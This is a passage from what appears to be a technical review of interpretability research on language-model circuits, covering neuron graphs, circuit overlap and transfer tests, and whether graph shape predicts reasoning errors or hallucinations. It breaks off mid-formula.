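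Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what they respond to. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, though the inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, most of which related to the fact. So a neuron graph of a single fact may be large even if each of its nodes is easy to name.

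The main published challenge concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the four conventional families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
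| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The group also re-examined the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert that is active on every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, the share kept under their rule rises from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model must keep 12% of them to stay within the same limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sent similar tokens to the same expert.

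These numbers weaken the claim that neuron activity is sparse, but they don't show whether each neuron has one main job. A model could use 286,000 neurons per token even if every one had a clear role. The count also covers everything the model does on a token, while a circuit covers one behaviour. Comparing it with the hundred or so features active at each position in an attribution graph would also be unfair, because a replacement model built from only those features often predicts a different token.

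*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Both kinds of node have drawbacks for classifying circuits by shape. Neuron graphs describe the model's own parts but may be too large to read without grouping. Feature graphs are smaller, but their shape partly reflects the transcoder, as the shift from loops to chains in Kenney's data suggests. Building both graphs for the same prompts would show which shapes they share. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* makes a first such comparison on the capitals questions.

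## When two circuits look different, do they compute different things?

Sorting circuits by their wiring is useful only if circuits that are wired differently also work differently. Many studies assume this and conclude that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of prompt when a search finds different edges for them.

The usual measure of similarity between circuits A and B is the Jaccard overlap,

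J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't always mean that their mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three other causes. The search may be unstable and return different edges each time it runs. Several small subgraphs may each reproduce the behaviour, for instance because the search can keep either input to an OR gate. Or the model may contain several working routes to the same answer. Comparing edges can't distinguish these cases from a real difference in mechanism, so researchers also need a transfer test, in which they take a circuit found on one kind of prompt and run it on another.

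### Many valid circuits in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a single explanation of a network. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and also proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network.

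Two different algorithms can give the same output for every input. For example, exclusive or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Alternatively, it could check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and output true if either check passes.

A language model can also contain very different circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subgraphs that both solve IOI with perfect accuracy but overlap by only 4.1%. Each can do the task alone, but this doesn't show that the intact model relies on both. The paper questions the common assumption that each behaviour has one privileged mechanism.

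### Circuits that follow the form of the prompt

If differences between circuits were only accidents of the search, they should not line up with anything about the prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that they do. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without a corrupted prompt:

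1. Start from the components that directly affect the answer's logit, and take each attention head among them that attends strongly from one position to another. On IOI, "strongly" means at least 2.5 times the weight that the position would get if the head spread its attention evenly.
2. Split the head's query–key matrix into paired directions. Each combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate signal.
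3. Score each candidate by its effect on the attention weight, then remove candidates from the highest score down until the weight falls below the threshold. The removed candidates become edges.
4. Repeat with the earlier heads that sent those signals.

They built 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders, with 100 prompts per combination. In ABBA prompts the correct name comes first ("Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to"), and in BABA prompts it comes second ("John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to"). They traced the prompts that each model answered correctly and described each circuit as a set of edges together with the directions those edges used. The distance between two circuits was 1 − J. They started with every circuit in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

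In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two families by name order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording into many smaller families, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, they tended to separate by name order, but without a sharp boundary. The families were also easier to separate when the comparison included directions than when it included only edges or only components. So the families differ partly in what the edges carry, which a wiring diagram doesn't show.

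Franco and colleagues then compared a representative circuit from each GPT-2 family. Head 9 in layer 9, a Name Mover Head, appears in both, but the signals that shape its query have roughly opposite directions in the two circuits. In the BABA circuit, four heads mark the correct name as the second item in a pair, and the Name Mover Head responds to that mark. In the ABBA circuit, it relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Language models wrote these descriptions from example texts, so they are only suggestive.

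A simpler explanation of the opposite signals is that the model could be using the same algorithm for both name orders, with one signal that encodes which name to choose. That signal would take opposite values, such as +1 when the correct name comes first and −1 when it comes second. The families are real, but without transfer tests it is unclear whether they are two mechanisms or two settings of the same mechanism.

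### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran transfer tests in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first showed that a faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama, they searched for circuits on addition, on entity binding (reading which object is in which box, then naming the object in one of them), and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping the top 5% of edges by EAP-IG score in each circuit.

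| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only its high scores might take it for a single mechanism.

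The same thing could happen unnoticed within one task. To check, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity (such as three people instead of two in IOI) or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the noise from the choice of test prompts. The table gives the number of variant pairs across the three models.

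| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. However, the noise threshold doesn't account for variation from repeating the search, which may explain some of the smaller failures.

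Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred neither way.

Rai and colleagues also tried to recover the groups without using each prompt's variant label. For each prompt, they marked the smallest set of edges that accounted for 99% of the total EAP-IG score, then reduced these marks to 20 numbers with principal component analysis. They grouped the prompts with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages, and searched for a separate circuit for each cluster. On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task.

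Within tasks, they set the number of clusters to the number of variants. For the seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction, 100% of IOI prompts and 87–99% of entity-binding prompts fell in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random split. The clusters' circuits clearly separated the two variants in four of the seven pairs, while random splits produced a boundary in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting at random. Clustering can suggest where mechanisms differ sharply, but it reveals little about subtler cases.

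### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues did the opposite, changing the words in the prompt while keeping the required computation fixed. They used the copying task from their comparison of search methods, in which the model must continue a repeated sequence of random words. They drew the words from four frequency bands, with centres ranging from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens of Pythia's training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. All the words were lowercase, and the bands had the same distribution of word lengths.

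They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each combination of five Pythia models and five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The last column of the table gives the edges found in all five conditions as a share of the average circuit's edges.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Edges found in all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 65.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 37.8% |
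| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 24.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 24.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 15.4% |

The last two columns are weak evidence of specialisation. Circuits for rare and common words seem to share little, and the larger models seem to have more circuitry for each band, but repeating the search within a band changes the circuit almost as much as switching bands does. The extra difference between bands is statistically reliable but very small, at 0.013 to 0.032.

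Frequency band had no significant effect on three measures of overall graph shape: density, clustering and diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between nodes). The model a circuit came from accounted for 93% of the variance in density, 68% in clustering and 64% in diameter. Average density fell from 0.150 in Pythia-70M to 0.036 in Pythia-1.4B, and average path length rose from 1.71 to 2.22.

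These results are a reason not to pool circuits from several models. Across all the circuits, the share of edges common to every condition correlated at 0.96 with relative circuit size, but within individual models the average correlation was 0.01. A classifier trained on pooled circuits could learn to recognise which model a circuit came from and appear to have learned something about mechanisms.

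### Transfer across frequency bands

To test whether the differing edges did different work, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the universal core, the edges that appear in all five conditions. They added further edges from one condition's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on its own condition

An efficiency of 100% means the added edges raise accuracy equally on all conditions, and an efficiency near 0% means they raise it only on the circuit's own condition. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the circuit's own condition and 73.3 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. In Pythia-70M, the gains were 12.2 and 9.9 points, an efficiency of 81%. The difference was 2.3 points in both models, so Pythia-1.4B's efficiency is higher because its gains were larger.

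The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one band. But in all five models, the gain on the circuit's own condition matches the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit, so the test appears to have added all of the circuit's edges outside the core. It therefore shows that whole circuits transfer well, but doesn't isolate the edges unique to a band.

A better test of those unique edges used a broader core, made of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. This core closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70M parameters, so edges found in only one condition were almost unnecessary in those models. They were also unstable, as only 1–2% of them appeared in all three searches for their band, compared with 57–82% of the edges in the universal core.

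The universal core, the set of edges found in every condition, contains much of the induction mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied. But the core alone recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in that model, so requiring an edge to appear in every condition is too strict. If several edges can do the same job and each search keeps a different one, the core contains none of them.

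The alternative circuits probably share a common core and differ only in some of their edges. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced the model's accuracy to at most 0.44%, so the remaining edges didn't contain a second complete circuit.

Averages across conditions hide an imbalance. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones, around 11 points below the rarer bands' own circuits, which averaged about 83%. This imbalance may reflect circuit size rather than specialisation for rare words. The rarer bands' circuits had more edges, which would help them on any input, and on the more common bands they slightly outperformed those bands' own circuits, which averaged about 91%.

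A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, also found broad transfer, with efficiencies of 94–99% across the bands matched for word length. The edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and the imbalance in transfer reversed in four of the five models. This reversal suggests the original imbalance was specific to the copying circuits rather than a general effect of word frequency.

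### Testing edges or whole components

The way researchers test a circuit can hide how many edges the circuit leaves out. Suppose component A feeds B, C and D, and the search keeps only the edge from A to B. Edge-level evaluation sends A's normal output to B and corrupted output to C and D. Source-level evaluation restores all of A's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any one of them, so the test includes two edges that the search rejected.

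Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the universal core's accuracy was between 12% and 62% at edge level and between 51% and 99% at source level, depending on the model. The gap was 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 in Pythia-1.4B, where a badly incomplete set of edges scored almost perfectly at source level.

These gaps are for the universal core, so they don't mean that published scores are typically 85 points too high. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B averaged 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could inflate that average by at most 12 points. The distortion matters most for partial circuits and for claims about particular edges. Source-level evaluation treats two circuits with the same source components as identical even if their edges differ, so it can't show whether those differences matter.

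### Swapping activations between prompts

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to copy an activation from one normal prompt into another and test whether the answer changes to match the source prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts with different correct answers. If rare and common words had incompatible internal representations, swaps between frequency bands should fail more often than swaps within one.

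The circuits that looked different did not compute different things. In the best layer of each model above 70M, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between swaps within a band and swaps across bands. In the first three layers, swapping never transferred the answer, so the test is sensitive to where the information is.

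The intervention is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it appears from the percentages. The best layer was the last one in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and close to the last in the two larger models. The residual stream probably contains the answer by then, so copying it would work even if the model had found the answer by different steps in different bands. The intervention shows that the bands share a format for the result, but the transfer tests are better evidence of how the models reach it.

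The researchers also found a real effect of word frequency that was not visible in the circuits. They converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer and recorded how far through the model the prediction settled on the final output. This happened 61–72% of the way through for common words and 78–90% for rare words. The prediction can therefore settle later for some inputs even when the circuit is much the same, though it is unclear why.

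### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

Failing to find different mechanisms is weak evidence unless the same tests can detect them when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

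Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall from the table, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. This confirmed, before any circuit search, that the rules used different components. The researchers then applied the same search and transfer tests to these six models.

| Measure | Same rule | Different rules |
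|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 0.999 | −0.056 |

(Transfer within a rule is a ratio of accuracies, while transfer between rules is the efficiency defined above.) Circuits of these sizes would overlap by 0.141 by chance, and circuits for different rules shared little beyond that. Edges from one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule. A circuit tested on the wrong rule chose the right answer over the other rule's answer 57.7% of the time, not far from guessing. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that use almost entirely different parts, but the control doesn't show that they would detect a subtler difference in a large pretrained model.

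For the copying task, the researchers estimate that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. They treat the 15 comparisons per model as independent, but these come from only three sets of prompts, so the test may be less sensitive than they estimate.

The test detected a small advantage (1.6 to 2.9 points) in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the kind of ablation because it disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. But zero ablation also reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, which left almost nothing to compare. The clearest support for their explanation comes from Pythia-160M, where the added edges still raised accuracy under zero ablation, by 12.7 points on both their own band and the others. The data rule out a large average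 advantage but not a small one. The circuits also record only edges between whole components, so they can't show whether bands use different features within a component or the same edge at different token positions.

### The same steps, carried out by different heads

Circuits can also change as training continues. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a Name Mover Head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on IOI stayed about the same.

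To check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they worked out the steps of the IOI circuit at the end of training. These were much the same as in GPT-2 small, except that heads that suppress repeated names helped to choose the answer instead of working against it. For each step, the researchers measured

importance = effect of ablating the heads in that step / effect of ablating every component that could influence the same target

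They applied this to earlier checkpoints of models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once the circuit had formed, the scores did not shift dramatically. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. Models of different sizes used similar steps, though Pythia-160M had no Duplicate Token Heads in its circuit. A list of heads from one checkpoint could therefore be wrong for the next, even though the description of the algorithm still held.

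The scores don't rule out other processes alongside these steps, and the researchers followed the algorithm for only one task. Their result also depends on describing the circuit by the roles of its heads. At that level, GPT-2 small also uses the same mechanism for ABBA and BABA prompts, since it relies on Name Mover Heads for both. Franco and colleagues found a difference because they looked at the signals those heads receive.

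### Do the findings conflict?

These results mostly concern different changes to the input. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying rule or the positions of the relevant words. Reversing the names in an IOI prompt changes which position holds the answer, and adding a third person changes how many names the model has to rule out. A model could reasonably use one mechanism for both common and rare words but several for different sentence structures.

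The division is not that neat, however. Bayat Makou and colleagues also changed the structure of their prompts by removing the ten unrelated words between the original sequence and its repetition. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the two versions had an overlap of 0.539, and the paper reports a transfer efficiency of 96.7%. The table gives the accuracies used to calculate that efficiency.

| Circuit found on | Tested without the extra words | Tested with the extra words |
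|---|---|---|
| Prompts without the extra words | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with the extra words | 88.9% | 92.4% |

The 96.7% comes from comparing each circuit's performance on the two kinds of prompt (across the rows). Rai and colleagues compare the two circuits on the same prompts (down the columns). On prompts with the extra words, the circuit found without them is 12 points worse than the circuit found with them. On prompts without the extra words, the circuit found with them is 6 points better. By Rai and colleagues' method, this pair would probably count as transferring only one way, though the first method makes the transfer look nearly perfect.

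The 86 one-way pairs are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms. A circuit found on hard prompts may include parts that aren't needed for easier ones. Rai and colleagues kept the same share of edges in every circuit, so unequal numbers of edges can't explain these pairs, but a search on easy prompts could still select edges that matter less for hard ones. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better candidates for separate mechanisms. They make up about 5% of the total, and four of them come from the 21 IOI pairs.

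The two bodies of work are compatible, and neither supports inferring a mechanism from edges alone. Circuits for copying rare and common words can share little more than a third of their edges, yet each still works on the other's words. In indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small can use the same Name Mover Head for both name orders but send it opposite signals. Classifying circuits only by their edges would separate the copying circuits and could easily miss the difference in IOI.

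## Can the shape of a circuit predict what the model will get right or wrong?

A graph's shape is a poor guide to mechanism, because circuits that look different can do the same work. It might still serve as a warning sign. If the graphs behind wrong answers tend to differ from the graphs behind right ones, a program could flag likely errors before anyone understands the graphs. Researchers usually test this in four steps:

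1. They collect many answers, or single steps of reasoning, and label each one right or wrong.
2. They build a graph for each and reduce it to a list of numbers, such as density and path length.
3. They train a classifier on part of the data to predict the label from these numbers.
4. They score the classifier on the rest of the data and compare it with simpler predictors, such as the model's own confidence.

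The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers get error scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers get 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A high AUROC means that the graph measurements help predict errors, but the circuit's shape may not be the reason. For instance, long problems produce both larger graphs and more mistakes, so graph size could predict errors only because it reflects problem length.

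### Wrong steps in written reasoning

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it solved problems step by step. The problems came from three datasets: Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

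For the expressions, the researchers kept a step's label only if two checks agreed. In the first, a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the step. In the second, the 8B model wrote out what remained of the expression after the step, and a program checked that its value still matched the original. GSM8K steps had only the first check. The researchers discarded everything after the first error, because it is unclear whether a sound calculation that uses a wrong number counts as right. On a sample of about 700 expression steps, the judge agreed with human labels 84.1% of the time. Most steps are correct, so much of that agreement could arise by chance, and a measure that corrects for this was only 0.26 out of 1.

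They built an attribution graph at the last token of every step. Each graph traces how learned features influence one next-token prediction. They then computed three families of measures from each graph.

| Family | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Global | Number of active features and remaining nodes, probability of the top next token, entropy of the prediction |
| Node | Activity and influence of the nodes, influence of the error nodes, number of active features in each layer |
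| Wiring | Density, edge weights, hubs, number of separate pieces, path lengths |

The table gives the AUROC of the resulting classifier and of the best alternative. Most of the alternatives were confidence scores or probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's activations as input.

| Dataset | Steps | Share wrong | Graph classifier | Best alternative | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
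|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 79.6% |

The arithmetic result is strong but still far from good enough to flag errors in practice. Of 10,000 steps, about 120 would be wrong. Catching 114 of them would also flag about 3,700 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would actually be wrong. The Boolean score is less certain because the test set has only about 50 wrong steps. With other standard classifiers, that score ranged from 61.7 to 76.4.

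Classifiers trained on one dataset did much worse on the others.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. The graphs may instead differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to errors. If word problems always give larger graphs than arithmetic, a size cutoff learned on one would be wrong for the other, even if errors changed graph size in the same direction in both. Rescaling the measures within each dataset before testing transfer would help separate these explanations.

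### How much of the signal is wiring?

The wiring measures contributed least. On arithmetic, removing them lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9, compared with 89.6 without the global family and 88.3 without the node family. Without the wiring measures, the classifier still beat the best alternative by 14 points. Removing one family at a time can understate its value, just as ablating one of two backup heads does, and Zhao and colleagues give no score for wiring alone. On present evidence, the activity of the features predicts these errors better than the connections among them do.

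Model confidence is one of the global measures, but it can't explain the arithmetic result. Used alone, the probability of the top token scored only 61.9, and entropy scored 60.0. The researchers also tested problems with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, and the classifier still scored highest at every level. This rules out the simplest effect of difficulty, that the classifier only recognises long expressions.

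The steps of a single problem may still differ in difficulty. A graph at the last token of a step describes how the model chooses what to write after that step, so it may leave out the choice that made the step wrong. The researchers also built graphs at the token just before each step. These scored 68.7 on Boolean expressions, 86.0 on arithmetic and 70.3 on GSM8K. On the word problems in GSM8K, the graph was as informative before the step as after it. The earlier graph may reflect a bad plan, or only that the model has reached a point where mistakes are likely.

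Another concern is that the judge labelling the GSM8K steps was told to mark introductory phrases and plain restatements as correct, so a classifier could gain by recognising such steps. However, a probe on the average token embedding, which contains little beyond the step's wording, scored only 55.9. Wording alone therefore seems to predict the labels poorly, at least for a simple classifier.

The researchers corrected two of the model's errors by intervening on its features. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers used its most informative measures to find an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. The model also evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as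 −42, but gave the correct answer, −41, when they amplified a multiplication feature.

These cases show that the features influence which operation the model uses, but not how often such repairs succeed or whether changing an unrelated feature would also have worked. Both interventions changed a feature's activity directly, so they are not evidence that the wiring caused the errors.

### Deeper graphs behind correct answers

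*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives wiring a larger role. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, but models often answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. The researchers tested Llama-3 8B Instruct on three sets of questions that require facts from several passages, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge the answers. For each set, they built attribution graphs for 500 right and 500 wrong answers, merging all the features at each token position into one node.

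They compared six measures. Graphs for correct answers had longer longest paths, more edges per node, higher density and more fan-ins, in which two nodes feed a third. These graphs also had fewer sets of three nodes with no edges between them, and a lower maximum PageRank. PageRank scores each node by how often a random walk along the edges would visit it, so a high maximum means visits are concentrated on one node. The researchers conclude that correct answers come from deeper, better integrated processing, and they report the same pattern in Qwen3 8B.

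The six measures are not six independent findings. For a graph with V nodes,

average degree = 2 · (V − 1) · density

so any two of size, density and degree determine the third. A denser graph also has fewer unconnected triples. If a share q of node pairs is connected at random, about (1 − q)³ of the triples have no edges.

Answer length could produce several of the differences. Each token is a node, so a longer answer gives a larger graph, and the longest path tends to grow with the graph. PageRank scores sum to 1, so their maximum tends to fall as nodes are added. The researchers retrieved a fixed amount of text for each question, which limits variation in the prompt, but they don't report controlling for answer length. The higher density is harder to attribute to length, since larger graphs are usually sparser.

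Guo and colleagues then trained a neural network to classify the graphs, using 500 from each question set for training and validation and 500 for testing. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right. This is a weak comparison because the self-check wasn't trained on labelled answers. The network also receives each node's type and sums over all the nodes, so it could learn to use the number of answer tokens. A classifier given only the lengths of the question and answer would be a better baseline.

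The intervention is stronger evidence, though for a different claim. On 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages, when the model answered wrongly, the question's tokens influenced each other less and had more influence on answer tokens taken from the passages. The researchers therefore multiplied the attention weights within the question by 1.5 in early layers and halved those to the passages. In later layers, they multiplied the weights between the question and the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy on these questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

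The rise supports the idea that the model relied too much on the passages too early. But the researchers tested the change on the same questions that had suggested it, and did not compare it with other ways of reweighting attention. They also don't report whether the graphs became deeper. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they don't explain the attention weights that the experiment changed.

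### Predicting performance from correlations

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, build graphs from correlations. The nodes, which they call neurons, are the coordinates of the residual stream in one layer (768 in GPT-2 small). The edge between two nodes is the correlation of their values over the tokens of a text, so the graph doesn't show which coordinates affect which. They then train a probe to predict the text's perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss, from the whole table of correlations.

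The tests used about 10,000 texts per model, with a fifth held out. In GPT-2 small, the correlations explained 91% of the variation in perplexity, while a probe on the activations explained about 40%. Results were similar in Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the method also worked in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The correlation probe had far more inputs, since 768 coordinates form almost 295,000 pairs. The correlations also vary with text length, which ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Two unrelated coordinates measured over t tokens typically show a chance correlation of about 1/√t, or 0.06 for the shortest texts and 0.03 for the longest. Models usually predict better when they have more context, so a probe that detected length could predict some of the variation in perplexity. Length is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the strongest 1% of correlations still explained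 more than 60% of the variation, and chance affects strong correlations less.

To test whether the models use this structure, Zheng and colleagues zeroed the hubs, the 1% of coordinates with the most connections, in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by 45.4% to 69.8%. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active ones lowered it less than zeroing the hubs did. The models therefore depend heavily on the hubs, but nearly 40 of the 50 top hubs were hubs in every text the researchers examined. A hub that is always present can't explain why the model predicts one text better than another, so the experiment doesn't test the relationship that the probe found.

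They also tested the method on false statements, where it improved accuracy by up to 9.73% over probes on activations. They paired questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with the benchmark's own true and false answers. The model read these answers instead of writing them, so the result is about recognising false text, not predicting the model's own mistakes. There were 5,918 samples from 817 questions, or about seven per question. Unless the split kept each question's samples together, most test questions could also have appeared in the training data.

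### Loops in attention

Another approach treats tokens as nodes and attention weights as edges. These graphs show which tokens each attention head attends to, but not what it copies from them. They are not circuits tested by ablation, and a large attention weight may make no difference to the output.

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, apply persistent homology to them. This is a tool from mathematical topology that records how long features such as loops survive as a graph changes. Suppose that the attention among four tokens changes over three layers as follows, ignoring direction:

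| Layer | Edges | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D | A–B–C |
| 2 | A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D, B–D | A–B–C and B–C–D |
| 3 | A–B, B–C, C–D, B–D | B–C–D |

The number of loops goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, and each loop lasts two layers. If layer 3 had lost B–D instead of A–C, the counts would be the same, but A–B–C would last three layers and B–C–D only one. Persistent homology distinguishes these cases. The version used here, zigzag persistence, allows edges to disappear as well as appear.

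The researchers average the attention of all the heads in each layer, keep the strongest 10% of the weights, and record how many layers each loop in the resulting graph lasts. They drop loops that last fewer than five layers and train a classifier on a summary of the rest. They hypothesize that accurate text produces stable loops, while fabricated text produces many brief ones.

Text length affects these loops directly. The number of independent loops is

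loops = edges − nodes + separate pieces

and keeping a fixed share of the weights makes the number of edges grow with the square of the number of tokens. A 100-token text has about 5,000 attention weights, so keeping 500 of them gives at least 400 loops. A 200-token text has about 20,000 weights and at least 1,800 loops. If fabricated passages tend to be longer or shorter than accurate ones, the classifier can use the difference, and Samaga and colleagues report no control for it.

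Their main tables give the best of several random seeds, and the averages over five seeds are lower. On FAVA, a set of passages in which people marked factual errors, the average AUROC was about 79 for all three models, compared with 68 to 72 for an earlier attention score. On TruthfulQA, the averages for two Llama models were 65.9 and 62.1, which are 7 and 4 points above the best baselines. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, the averages were 68.3 and 67.3, about 6 and 2 points below the best baselines.

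A classifier trained on graphs from Vicuna-7B also worked on graphs from Llama-3-8B, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that different models have similar attention patterns when they hallucinate. But the FAVA labels belong to fixed passages, so both models processed the same text. We would also expect transfer if the classifier had learned a property of the passages, such as length.

### Bottlenecks in attention

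Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, look for bottlenecks, where information from many tokens has to pass through one. They measure these with Forman–Ricci curvature, which gives each edge a score that falls as its two ends acquire other connections. In their formula, if every edge has weight 1 and direction is ignored, the curvature of the edge between u and v is

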